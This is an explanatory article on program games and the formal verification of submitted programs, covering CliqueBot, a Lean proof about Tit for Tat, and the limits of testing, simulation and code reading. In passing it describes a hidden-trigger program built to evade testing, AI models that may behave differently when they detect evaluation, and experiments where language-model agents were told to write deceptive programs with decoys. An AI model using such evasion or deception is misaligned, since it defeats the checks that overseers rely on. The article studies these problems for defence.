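# Formal verification of programs that agents submit to play for them, and its limits

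## Programs submitted in place of moves, and what it means to verify one

A program game, also called an open-source game, is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other programs' source code before it picks a move for its owner, and the moves earn the same points as if the players had chosen them directly. The theory goes back to the 1980s. Program games are appealing largely because they let players make commitments that others can check, since players can't change their programs after submitting them and the other side can read them before any move is made.

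People now run these games as well as theorise about them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write Python programs that played each other in ten-round matches. Before writing its next program, each model could inspect its opponent's most recent one. The researchers count "formal verifiability" among the format's advantages. Formally verifying a program means establishing, by machine-checked proof or exhaustive analysis, that it meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every input that the model of the situation allows.

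Games are one of several settings where people run programs written by strangers. Operating systems load extensions from outside developers and run them close to the core of the machine. Blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out according to rules in their code. AI agents write small tools during a task and hand them to a user's computer or another agent to run. In each case, an agent, the submitter, hands in a program, and another party, the host, runs it or relies on it. The host wants to know what the program will do before it runs.

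### The program game

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and score as follows (the row player's points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each look after their own score both defect and get 1 apiece, although they would get 3 apiece if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

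In the program game built on this table, the players choose programs. Write $\mathrm{run}(p, q)$ for the move that program $p$ makes after reading program $q$. If the players submit $p$ and $q$, their moves are $\mathrm{run}(p, q)$ and $\mathrm{run}(q, p)$, and the table gives the points for those moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player could have scored more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

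Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, introduced the term "program equilibrium" and tied it to von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee in 1984, Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Rubinstein in 1998 had already described the same cooperative program that Tennenholtz used. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with originating the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further, although McAfee's paper came four years before Howard's.

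The definition does not specify what happens if a program never returns a move, or how a program gets its own source code to use in comparisons. Both matter once proofs are involved. Two programs that each simulate the other, for instance, can run forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes either that programs always halt or that the game assigns a default move, such as defection, to any program that does not. The note mostly gives each program its own source code as an extra input, but points out that the results would be the same if programmers instead wrote programs that reproduce their own source code (quines).

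### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The cooperative program that all four of those early authors described takes a few lines:

```python
def move(own_source, opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == own_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls programs of this type CliqueBots. Two players who both submit this text score 3 each. If one of them switches to any program with a different text, CliqueBot defects against it, and the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give the argument for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs: a lone deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is below the payoff for mutual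 cooperation.

The table of points is the same as before, but in the ordinary game a player can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing the other player's move. Here, a player has to change their program's text to change its behaviour, and the other program reads that text. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the cooperation depends on this link between behaviour and text. If each player could always swap in a program that makes whatever move they like and that the opponent's program cannot tell apart from the original, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody randomises over programs) would be exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

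The program game adds a cooperative equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even under full transparency. If both players submit a program that always defects, a player who switches programs alone still faces a defector and gets at most 1.

The cooperative equilibrium is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which calls the program IsMeBot, considers a version with a small change to its code, such as an added comment, that has no effect on what the program does. When the original plays this version, each program finds that the texts differ and defects, so both players get 1 even though both wanted to cooperate. This mismatched pair isn't even an equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff to 3 by adopting the other's exact text. But if both switch at once, the texts still differ. CliqueBot therefore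 doesn't help players who cannot agree on the exact text beforehand. Later authors replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, which tolerates such differences.

### The vocabulary of verification

A host who wants more assurance than reading a program's code can provide must first state what the program should do. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or never do. "Plays fairly" is too vague to be a specification, but "never defects in the round right after the opponent cooperated" becomes one once someone has defined rounds and moves mathematically.

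A specification describes how a program should behave, but agents submit program text, so verification needs a semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what each program text does when it runs. The semantics of a small language can be compact. Duclaux and colleagues, who built a machine-checked theory of program games, define theirs as a relation that holds when a program plays a given move in a match between two given programs, with a given amount of "fuel". Fuel limits how long the evaluation may run, which keeps the definition meaningful even when programs simulate one another. The semantics of a large everyday language such as Python is much bigger, and a proof about a Python program is only as reliable as the description of Python it uses.

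A proof here is a finite chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, that ends in the statement that the program meets its specification. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proof or, in some arrangements, the submitted program itself.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts every program that meets the specification. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. One can see CliqueBot as a crude checker for the specification "this program will cooperate with me". It is sound because it accepts only its exact copy, which does cooperate with it. But it is very far from complete, because it rejects even a program that always cooperates, which meets the specification. That incompleteness alone can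 make two players lose 2 points each, even if neither tried to cheat.

In a second, related sense, a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. If a checker accepts exactly the valid proofs of a sound system, then every statement whose proof it accepts is true.

The last term, trusted base, means everything that must work correctly for a verified guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the runtime, the hardware and every assumption that the proof states. Verification always leaves some trusted base, but it replaces trust in a stranger's program with trust in a fixed set of components that the host can choose once and examine at leisure.

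### A proof about Tit for Tat

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two programs play round after round and add up their points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also require here that twice the reward for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the best and worst payoffs, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. The usual payoffs meet this condition, since the first total is 6 and the second is 5.

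Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, whose results Axelrod published in 1980. It did surprisingly well, partly because it is so hard to exploit. One can prove that it never trails any opponent by more than 5 points, at any stage of a game of any length.

The opponent's lead is its total score minus Tit for Tat's. The lead never exceeds 5, but a round-by-round induction that assumes only this bound cannot prove it. If the lead were 5 and Tit for Tat were about to cooperate, the opponent could defect and gain 5 points while Tit for Tat gained none, which would raise the lead to 10. This situation never arises, but the bound alone does not rule it out.

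The proof still needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is always true. An invariant usually has to be stronger than the claim being proved. Here, it is enough to show that the lead is exactly 0 whenever Tit for Tat is about to cooperate and exactly 5 whenever it is about to defect.

Before the first round, nobody has any points and Tit for Tat is about to cooperate, so the invariant holds. After that, Tit for Tat can be in either of two states and the opponent can make either of two moves, which gives four cases.

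| Tit for Tat is about to | Lead before | Opponent's move | Points (opponent, Tit for Tat) | Lead after | Tit for Tat's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 0 | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0 | cooperate |
| cooperate | 0 | defects | 5, 0 | 5 | defect |
| defect | 5 | cooperates | 0, 5 | 0 | cooperate |
| defect | 5 | defects | 1, 1 | 5 | defect |

In each row, the last two columns agree with the invariant, since a lead of 0 goes with cooperation next and a lead of 5 goes with defection next. Every possible round therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds after any number of rounds. Since the invariant allows only leads of 0 and 5, the lead never exceeds 5.

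The proof covers every opponent because it does not refer to the opponent's code. An opponent may read Tit for Tat's source, plan a hundred rounds ahead, toss coins or consult a language model, but it still makes one of two moves each round, and the four rows of the table of points cover both. Over 200 rounds there are $2^{200}$ possible sequences of moves, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, and the same four rows cover all of them. The table does not cover an opponent that never returns a move, so the game needs a rule for that case, such as counting a missing move as defection.

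The bound is also the best possible. A program that always defects takes 5 points in the first round and 1 in each round after that, so it finishes ten rounds with 14 points to Tit for Tat's 9. The invariant also implies that Tit for Tat never finishes ahead of its opponent, because the opponent's lead is never negative. Tit for Tat did well in tournaments by scoring decently with many opponents.

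Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove a more general version. They call Tit for Tat essentially unbeatable in a game if no opponent's total can ever exceed Tit for Tat's by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round, which is 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. They show that this holds in every symmetric game with two players and two moves. The invariant follows from their argument. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each move is given a number, 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and the opponent's gain on Tit for Tat in any round is the opponent's number minus Tit for Tat's. After the first round, Tit for Tat's number is always the opponent's number from the round before. When the rounds are added up, everything therefore cancels except the opponent's latest number minus the number of Tit for Tat's opening move, which is 0,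 so the opponent's lead equals the number of its last move.

Duersch and colleagues also show that, among symmetric two-player games, Tit for Tat is essentially unbeatable only in those where such a numbering of the moves exists, which are called exact potential games. Rock-paper-scissors has no such numbering. An opponent who always plays the move that beats its own previous move will beat Tit for Tat in every round from the second on, so its lead grows without limit. The theorem is therefore about Tit for Tat with a particular table of payoffs. If a host raised the 5 in the table to 7, the original claim would be false, though the same proof would work with 7 in place of 5.

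### The same theorem in Lean

A proof on paper relies on a reader who doesn't nod off in the third row. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs. Lean is among the most widely used. The Tit for Tat theorem could go into it like this:

```lean
inductive Move where
  | C
  | D

-- points for a player's own move against the other player's move
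def pay : Move → Move → Int
  | .C, .C => 3
  | .C, .D => 0
  | .D, .C => 5
  | .D, .D => 1

-- Tit for Tat's next move, given the opponent's moves so far, latest first
def titForTat : List Move → Move
  | []     => .C
  | m :: _ => m

-- the opponent's lead after those moves
def lead : List Move → Int
  | []     => 0
  | m :: h => lead h + pay m (titForTat h) - pay (titForTat h) m

theorem lead_invariant (h : List Move) :
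    (titForTat h = .C ∧ lead h = 0) ∨ (titForTat h = .D ∧ lead h = 5)

theorem never_far_behind (h : List Move) : lead h ≤ 5
```

The definition of `lead` works backwards through the game, taking the lead before the latest move, adding what the opponent earned in that round and subtracting what Tit for Tat earned. The last line is the specification that the lead is at most 5 for every finite list `h` of the opponent's moves. Each theorem still needs a proof after it. The invariant is proved by induction on the length of the list, using the four cases of the table, and the final theorem follows immediately because 0 and 5 are both at most 5.

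Lean checks everything after the statements, so no one has to reread the four cases. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that automate stretches of reasoning, and tactics can be large and buggy. But each tactic has to produce a complete, detailed proof, which a small core program called the kernel checks. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing but check such proofs, so a faulty tactic leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

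Somebody has to read the definitions. The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. Suppose whoever wrote `lead` had accidentally swapped the two `pay` terms in its last line. The function would then compute Tit for Tat's lead over the opponent, which is always 0 or −5. The final theorem would still be true and still be named `never_far_behind`, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But it would mean that Tit for Tat never gets more than 5 points *ahead*, and a host who read only the name and the tick mark would have learned nothing about losses.

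The reader also has to judge two things that are not in the file. The first is whether "every finite list of moves" covers "every opponent", including opponents that plan, toss coins or fall silent. The second is whether the two-line function `titForTat` behaves like the submitted program, which may be forty lines of Python with error handling. The Lean theorem is only about the two-line function. Extending it to the Python program requires either a second proof, based on a semantics of Python, or an assumption that the two behave alike, which becomes part of the trusted base.

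The host must also check that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the editor can show tick marks for a theorem even when something it depends on uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on. Three standard ones are harmless, and any others need an explanation. When the proof comes from someone with a motive to mislead, the Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator. The host writes the theorem statement in its own file, and comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, rechecks it outside, and confirms that it proves the host's statement. The host must still trust Lean's logic, comparator and its sandbox, and its own reading of the statement, and must assume that the checkers in use don't all share a bug.

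In large developments this division of labour saves much reading. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) comes with about 3,700 lines of Lean, which its author produced in a long interaction with the language model Claude Opus 4.7. It includes a table that matches every numbered result to its Lean theorem, and a referee can run comparator without auditing the proof modules. Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues, which has about 159,000 lines and some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Its results depend on ten definitions and a published library of mathematical logic that they take on trust. They call the ten definitions their trusted base, a narrower use of the term that excludes the kernel and the machine. They say that only a fraction of the lines needs reading.

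Duclaux and colleagues hold that a proof's origin is irrelevant to its validity, since the kernel checks every theorem. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attempts to deceive. Both positions seem right. A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, but code that runs while Lean builds a project can change how Lean interprets a statement, or tamper with the computer doing the checking. Duclaux and colleagues left mainly the proofs to the agents and designed the definitions and statements themselves, which is work the kernel cannot help with.

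## How proof differs from testing, simulation and reading the code

A host can learn a good deal about a submitted program without proving anything. It can test the program by running it before the game on inputs the host picks, or simulate it by running it during the game on the input the program is about to face. A person or a language model can also read the code and predict what it will do. These methods usually take less work than a proof, and they are the only checks that most software gets.

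### Testing

Suppose a submitter promises that its program never defects in the round right after the opponent cooperated. Tit for Tat keeps this promise. The following program almost does:

```python
TRIGGER = "CDDCDCCCDDCDCDDCCDDC"

def move(opponent_moves):
    if opponent_moves == TRIGGER:
        return "D"
    if opponent_moves == "":
        return "C"
    return opponent_moves[-1]
```

It plays Tit for Tat, except that it defects in round 21 if the opponent's first 20 moves exactly match the list. The list ends with a cooperation, so this defection breaks the promise. An opponent can play 20 rounds in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 ways, and only one of them triggers the defection. A host who runs 10,000 matches with random moves has about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need about 727,000 matches for a 50% chance. Test opponents with simple patterns, such as always cooperating or alternating,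 will never trigger it. Someone who knows the list can trigger it on the first attempt.

The host could instead run the program on all 1,048,576 sequences, which takes a computer seconds. This would be a small formal verification, because it covers every possible case in the first 21 rounds. It works only if the program is deterministic and its input is just a short list of moves. Over 200 rounds there are far too many sequences to run, and in a program game the program also reads the opponent's source code, which can be any text.

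The proof about Tit for Tat needed only four cases because the code shows that its next move depends only on the opponent's last one. No amount of testing can show this, since a million test results that fit Tit for Tat may also fit a program with a trigger that the tests missed. Anyone who tries to write the four-case proof for the program above will get stuck, even if they don't suspect a trigger, because the code doesn't support the step from "the opponent cooperated" to "the program cooperates next".

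The program still satisfies the bound from the Tit for Tat proof. It never trails by more than 5 points, because its extra defection only moves the score in its favour. A host who had asked for a proof of that bound would have received a valid one, but it would not have shown whether the promise was kept.

### Undetectable deviations

A tester sees how a program behaves on the tests, but the submitter can change how it behaves elsewhere without changing those results. The theorem by Duclaux and colleagues about programs that an opponent can't tell apart covers this case.

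In their model, each program receives some information about its opponent in place of the opponent's source code. Write $\tau_2(p)$ for what player 2's program observes when player 1 submits $p$. Formally, this is a probability distribution over the programs that player 1 might have submitted. Under full transparency it puts all its weight on $p$, and under no transparency it is the same for every $p$. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program $p$ they might submit, every observation $m$ their program might receive and every move $x$, there is a program $r$ such that:

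- $\tau_2(r) = \tau_2(p)$, so player 2's program can't tell $r$ from $p$;
- $r$ plays $x$ when it observes $m$.

The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles swapped. If both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the ordinary game's pure Nash equilibria.

To prove this, suppose the players make the moves $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a program equilibrium, and let $x$ be player 1's best reply to $a_2$. By the definition, player 1 could have submitted a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays $x$. Player 2's program would observe the same thing and still play $a_2$, so player 1 would get the payoff for $x$ against $a_2$. Since the original pair of programs was an equilibrium, that payoff can't be higher than the one player 1 had, so $a_1$ is also a best reply to $a_2$. The same argument works for player 2, so the two moves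 form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if each player submits a program that always plays its part of a pure Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by switching programs, whatever the programs observe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that cooperate earn 3 each, but a player with undetectable deviations could swap in a lookalike that defects and earn 5. If even one player has this option, both defect in any pure equilibrium. The proof treats the players separately, so the player with this option must make a best reply, which here means defecting. The other player would then get 0 by cooperating but could guarantee at least 1 with a program that always defects, so they must defect too.

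Duclaux and colleagues apply the result to black-box testing, where one side sees only how the other's program behaves on a set of test inputs. The submitter can then deviate undetectably on every input outside the set. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs. They note that AI evaluations raise the same worry, because a model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently.

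A checked proof changes what the other player observes. If player 2 observes a valid proof that player 1's program cooperates in this match, then every program that could have produced that observation cooperates. No defecting lookalike exists, so the theorem no longer applies. A proof of some other property, such as the bound on Tit for Tat's losses, would not rule out a defecting lookalike.

### Simulation

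CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, compares texts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that runs the opponent instead:

```python
def move(own_source, opponent_source):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent_source, own_source)
```

Here `epsilon` (ε) is a small positive probability, and `run` returns the move its first argument makes after reading its second. The program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the resulting move. Later papers call this program εGroundedFairBot.

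When the program plays a copy of itself, the copy may run another copy, and so on. Each run stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts one more. The chance that the chain goes beyond $n$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If $R$ is the average number of runs, then $R = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)R$, which gives $R = 1/\varepsilon$. With ε at 0.1, that is ten runs on average, the original and nine nested inside it. The innermost run cooperates, the run around it copies that move, and so on outwards, so two copies always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, with the nested runs taking the place of earlier rounds.

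A program that always defects gets 5 points when εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright and 1 point otherwise, for an average of $5\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon$. This is at most 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, when ε is at most 1/2.

That isn't quite enough for an equilibrium, because an opponent can also defect some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability $p$ against εGroundedFairBot. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$, and the opponent's average score is

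$$1 + 4\varepsilon + (3 - 5\varepsilon)p - (1-\varepsilon)p^2.$$

At $p = 1$ this equals 3. If ε is at most 1/3, the score keeps rising from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, so no opponent averages more than 3. If ε is above 1/3, an opponent can average more than 3 by defecting occasionally, even when always defecting would not achieve this. For instance, with ε at 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02.

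| ε | Average runs in self-play | Average score for always defecting | Best average score for any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 3.125 |

Simulation produces the cooperation, but a proof shows that no opponent can profitably exploit the program. The formula covers every opponent because it depends on only one fact about each, the probability $p$. The proof also assumes that the opponent returns a move and behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real match. An opponent that could tell the two apart would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match and collect 5 points. A program might be able to tell them apart by reading a clock or counting how many calls deep it is running.

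Simulation has practical advantages over proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, points out that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, while running it is still easy. Simulation also treats two programs that act the same way alike, even if their comments or the order of their lines differ.

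A simulation establishes very little beyond the match at hand, though. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behaviour, which is true of the run that took place. One run shows what a deterministic opponent will do on that input, but it gives only one sample of a randomized opponent's behaviour.

A trust game from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper shows how much a single simulation can miss. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or plays fair and returns $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation plays fair. If player 2's program plays fair with probability $f$, player 2 earns $f(6 - 4f)$ on average. A program that always plays fair earns $2, but one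 that plays fair three times in four earns $2.25, so player 2 does better by cheating occasionally. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both play fair, player 2 earns $f^2(6-4f)$ on average, which is highest when player 2's program always plays fair ($f = 1$). Player 1 then has a reason to expect that player 2 chose an honest program, but still has no guarantee about any particular match.

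### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program equilibria can sustain a wide range of outcomes, provided the players can reach the payoffs by choosing their moves independently and each player gets at least their minimax value. This is the lowest score the others can hold a player to when that player replies as well as possible, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. His proof used programs that compare their texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether programs that only run one another can sustain as wide a range.

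Oesterheld's original program breaks down with more than two players. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts on average $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new runs. For any ε below 1/2 this is more than one, so the runs can multiply forever. A replacement program starts by drawing a random number that limits how deep its simulations can go. It then passes each program it simulates a shortened copy of its own list of random numbers, so copies of the same design draw smaller limits and the simulations eventually stop. For small ε the average running time is still infinite because the same simulations keep recurring, but storing and reusing each result makes it finite.

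*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that if these programs all share the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach with coordinated moves, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. If each program has only its own private random numbers, they cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

The counterexample involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The others therefore have to act together, which they can't do reliably without shared random numbers. A pirate's program can run off with probability 3/4 in such a way that each of the others notices at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other, so quite often only one of them notices. The deviating pirate averages at least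 10.65 pieces against any response, more than the 10 from cooperating, so equal sharing isn't an equilibrium.

The paper extends this result to all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, under a mild condition that rules out programs that punish by never halting. So without shared randomness, simulation sustains fewer outcomes than comparing texts does. An exception is games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. In those games, simulation with private randomness can sustain every outcome that players can reach independently and that gives each of them strictly more than their minimax value. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in games in general.

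### Reading the code

The crudest way to read an opponent's program is to search it for a particular word. In *49*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld described a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs cooperated if they found a certain word in the opponent's code. As Oesterheld recalls it, the winner contained the words these programs searched for and defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament in which many entrants used the same kind of check. He thinks simple checks can still be better than nothing for programs that can't do much computation.

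Language models can write subtler checks. In one experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that judge how similar the opponent's code is to their own, using tools such as keyword searches and pattern matching. The model wrote each player's program independently for ten matches of 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. This is a large improvement on CliqueBot, but every program in the experiment was designed to cooperate. The trigger program above differs from plain Tit for Tat by only a few lines, so a check for similar text could easily accept it.

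A language model can also read the code. To measure how well models do this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a benchmark called SPARC from 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a public Python library. The strategies run from 23 to 278 lines, and 85 of them use randomness. Given a strategy's source code, the model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers determined the correct answers by running the strategies.

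Twelve models were tested on three versions of the code: the original, one with its comments and class names removed, and one with nearly all its names replaced by random strings. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

| Model | Answer | Original | Comments and class names removed | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | direct | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
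| DeepSeek-R1 | direct | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small | direct | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise names like "TitForTat". All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But even the best model in the table misjudged about 29 of the 239 programs, on a question about a single opponent and ten rounds. For the 154 strategies without randomness, running the program answers that question with certainty.

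The models did significantly worse on strategies that use randomness, which may be partly due to how the benchmark's labels were produced. A strategy that defects with a 5% chance each round has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so whether it is labeled cooperative depends on chance in the run used to label it. The benchmark also contains no programs written to fool a reader, which are the programs a host has most reason to fear.

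Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, developed a related approach at about the same time. They use a language model as an "approximate interpreter" of other players' code. The model reads an opponent's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using the scores from play and the results of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. They report that the method solves several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. They present it as a practical relaxation of formal verification, which is impossible for arbitrary programs. But it loses the guarantee that formal verification provides, because neither a model's interpretation nor a passed unit test covers untried inputs.

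### Programs written to deceive

In their main experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players over ten successive matches, with ten repetitions of each pairing. They instructed some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponent where that helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, and if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

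The agents' programs examined the opponent's source most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents adapted between matches instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but didn't score substantially better than their opponents.

They were also the only agents that used feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead, with any frequency. However, another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs, and it saw each agent's written plan as well as its code, while opponents saw only the code. It could therefore have counted a program as a feint because the plan was deceptive, even if little of the deception reached the code.

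The one deceptive program printed in full in the paper looks like such a case. The agent planned to play the Coin Game by looking one step ahead, predicting the opponent's move and choosing the best reply. It also planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, misleading comments, and bland names for the functions that did the real work. The finished program has no decoy and no comments (the coding instructions forbade comments), and its look-ahead loop is easy to see. It does have one of the bland names, `score_after`.

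The printed program also contains what looks like an honest mistake. It was meant to maximise the agent's points minus the opponent's. Taking the opponent's coin changes that difference by 3, since the agent gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, but `score_after` counts it as 2. A match may not reveal the error, because the program may still choose good moves, and a reader looking for deception could overlook it. An attempt to prove that the function computes the difference correctly would have to fail at that line. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not formally verify any of the programs in their study, and they leave open whether code written by language models can satisfy machine-checkable safety proofs.

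## Which properties can be stated and proved

Whether a submitted program can pass formal verification depends partly on which property the host wants proved. The host can check that a program contains no network call by searching its text. Proving that it never defects first requires an argument about every possible match. The host may not be able to formally state the requirement that a program doesn't mean to deceive.

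### Text and behaviour

"Contains no network call" is a property of the program's text if it means that no line calls a function on a fixed list of networking functions. A checker can decide this by reading through the program. It needs no semantics, because the property doesn't depend on what the lines do when they run.

"Never sends anything over the network" is a property of a program's behaviour, and a check that searches the program's text for network calls can be wrong in either direction. A program may contain a network call in a branch that no input can reach, so it fails the check although it never goes online. Another program may assemble the text of a network call from harmless-looking pieces and pass it to Python's `exec`, which runs text as code, so it passes a naive check and then goes online.

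A host can ban `exec` and every similar route as well. If the list of banned routes is complete, the text check is sound for the behavioural property, though it still rejects some harmless programs. Showing that the list is complete takes an argument about the whole programming language, but one such argument covers all future submissions.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport described both under these names in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the first formal definition of liveness. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If an execution terminates, its last state is repeated forever. A property $P$ is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions are in $P$. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma,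 an execution is a complete history of play.

$P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_{\le n}\,\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ states of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. "Never defects first" means the program never defects unless the opponent defected in an earlier round. If a program violates this property, it does so in a particular round, and the history up to that round is enough to refute the claim, whatever happens later.

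Proving a safety property requires an invariant. To prove that Tit for Tat never defects first, the invariant is "if the opponent has not defected so far, Tit for Tat is about to cooperate". This holds at the start, and every round preserves it. The program with the hidden 20-move trigger also never defects first, because the trigger list contains defections by the opponent.

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite history $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

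$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

A program "always returns to cooperation in the end" if after every round there is a later one in which it cooperates. A million defections in a row don't disprove this, because the program might cooperate next. Tit for Tat doesn't have this property, because it never cooperates after the first round against an opponent that always defects.

The following program will always cooperate again, whatever the opponent does. It starts by cooperating and punishes a defection with a spell of defections, which lasts one round the first time, two the second time, and so on. During a spell it ignores the opponent's moves, and after each spell it cooperates for at least one round. The number of punishment rounds left in a spell is a whole number that drops by 1 every round, so it must eventually reach zero. The spell then ends, and the program cooperates.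 Proofs of liveness generally need a quantity like this, and computer scientists call them well-foundedness arguments.

Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. "Cooperates at least once in every ten rounds" is a safety property, because ten defections in a row refute it. The escalating program violates it against a persistent defector once its spells of defection reach ten rounds. Similarly, the liveness property "eventually returns a move" becomes the safety property "returns a move within one second". A host who can accept a deadline should usually ask for one, because a breach can then be observed.

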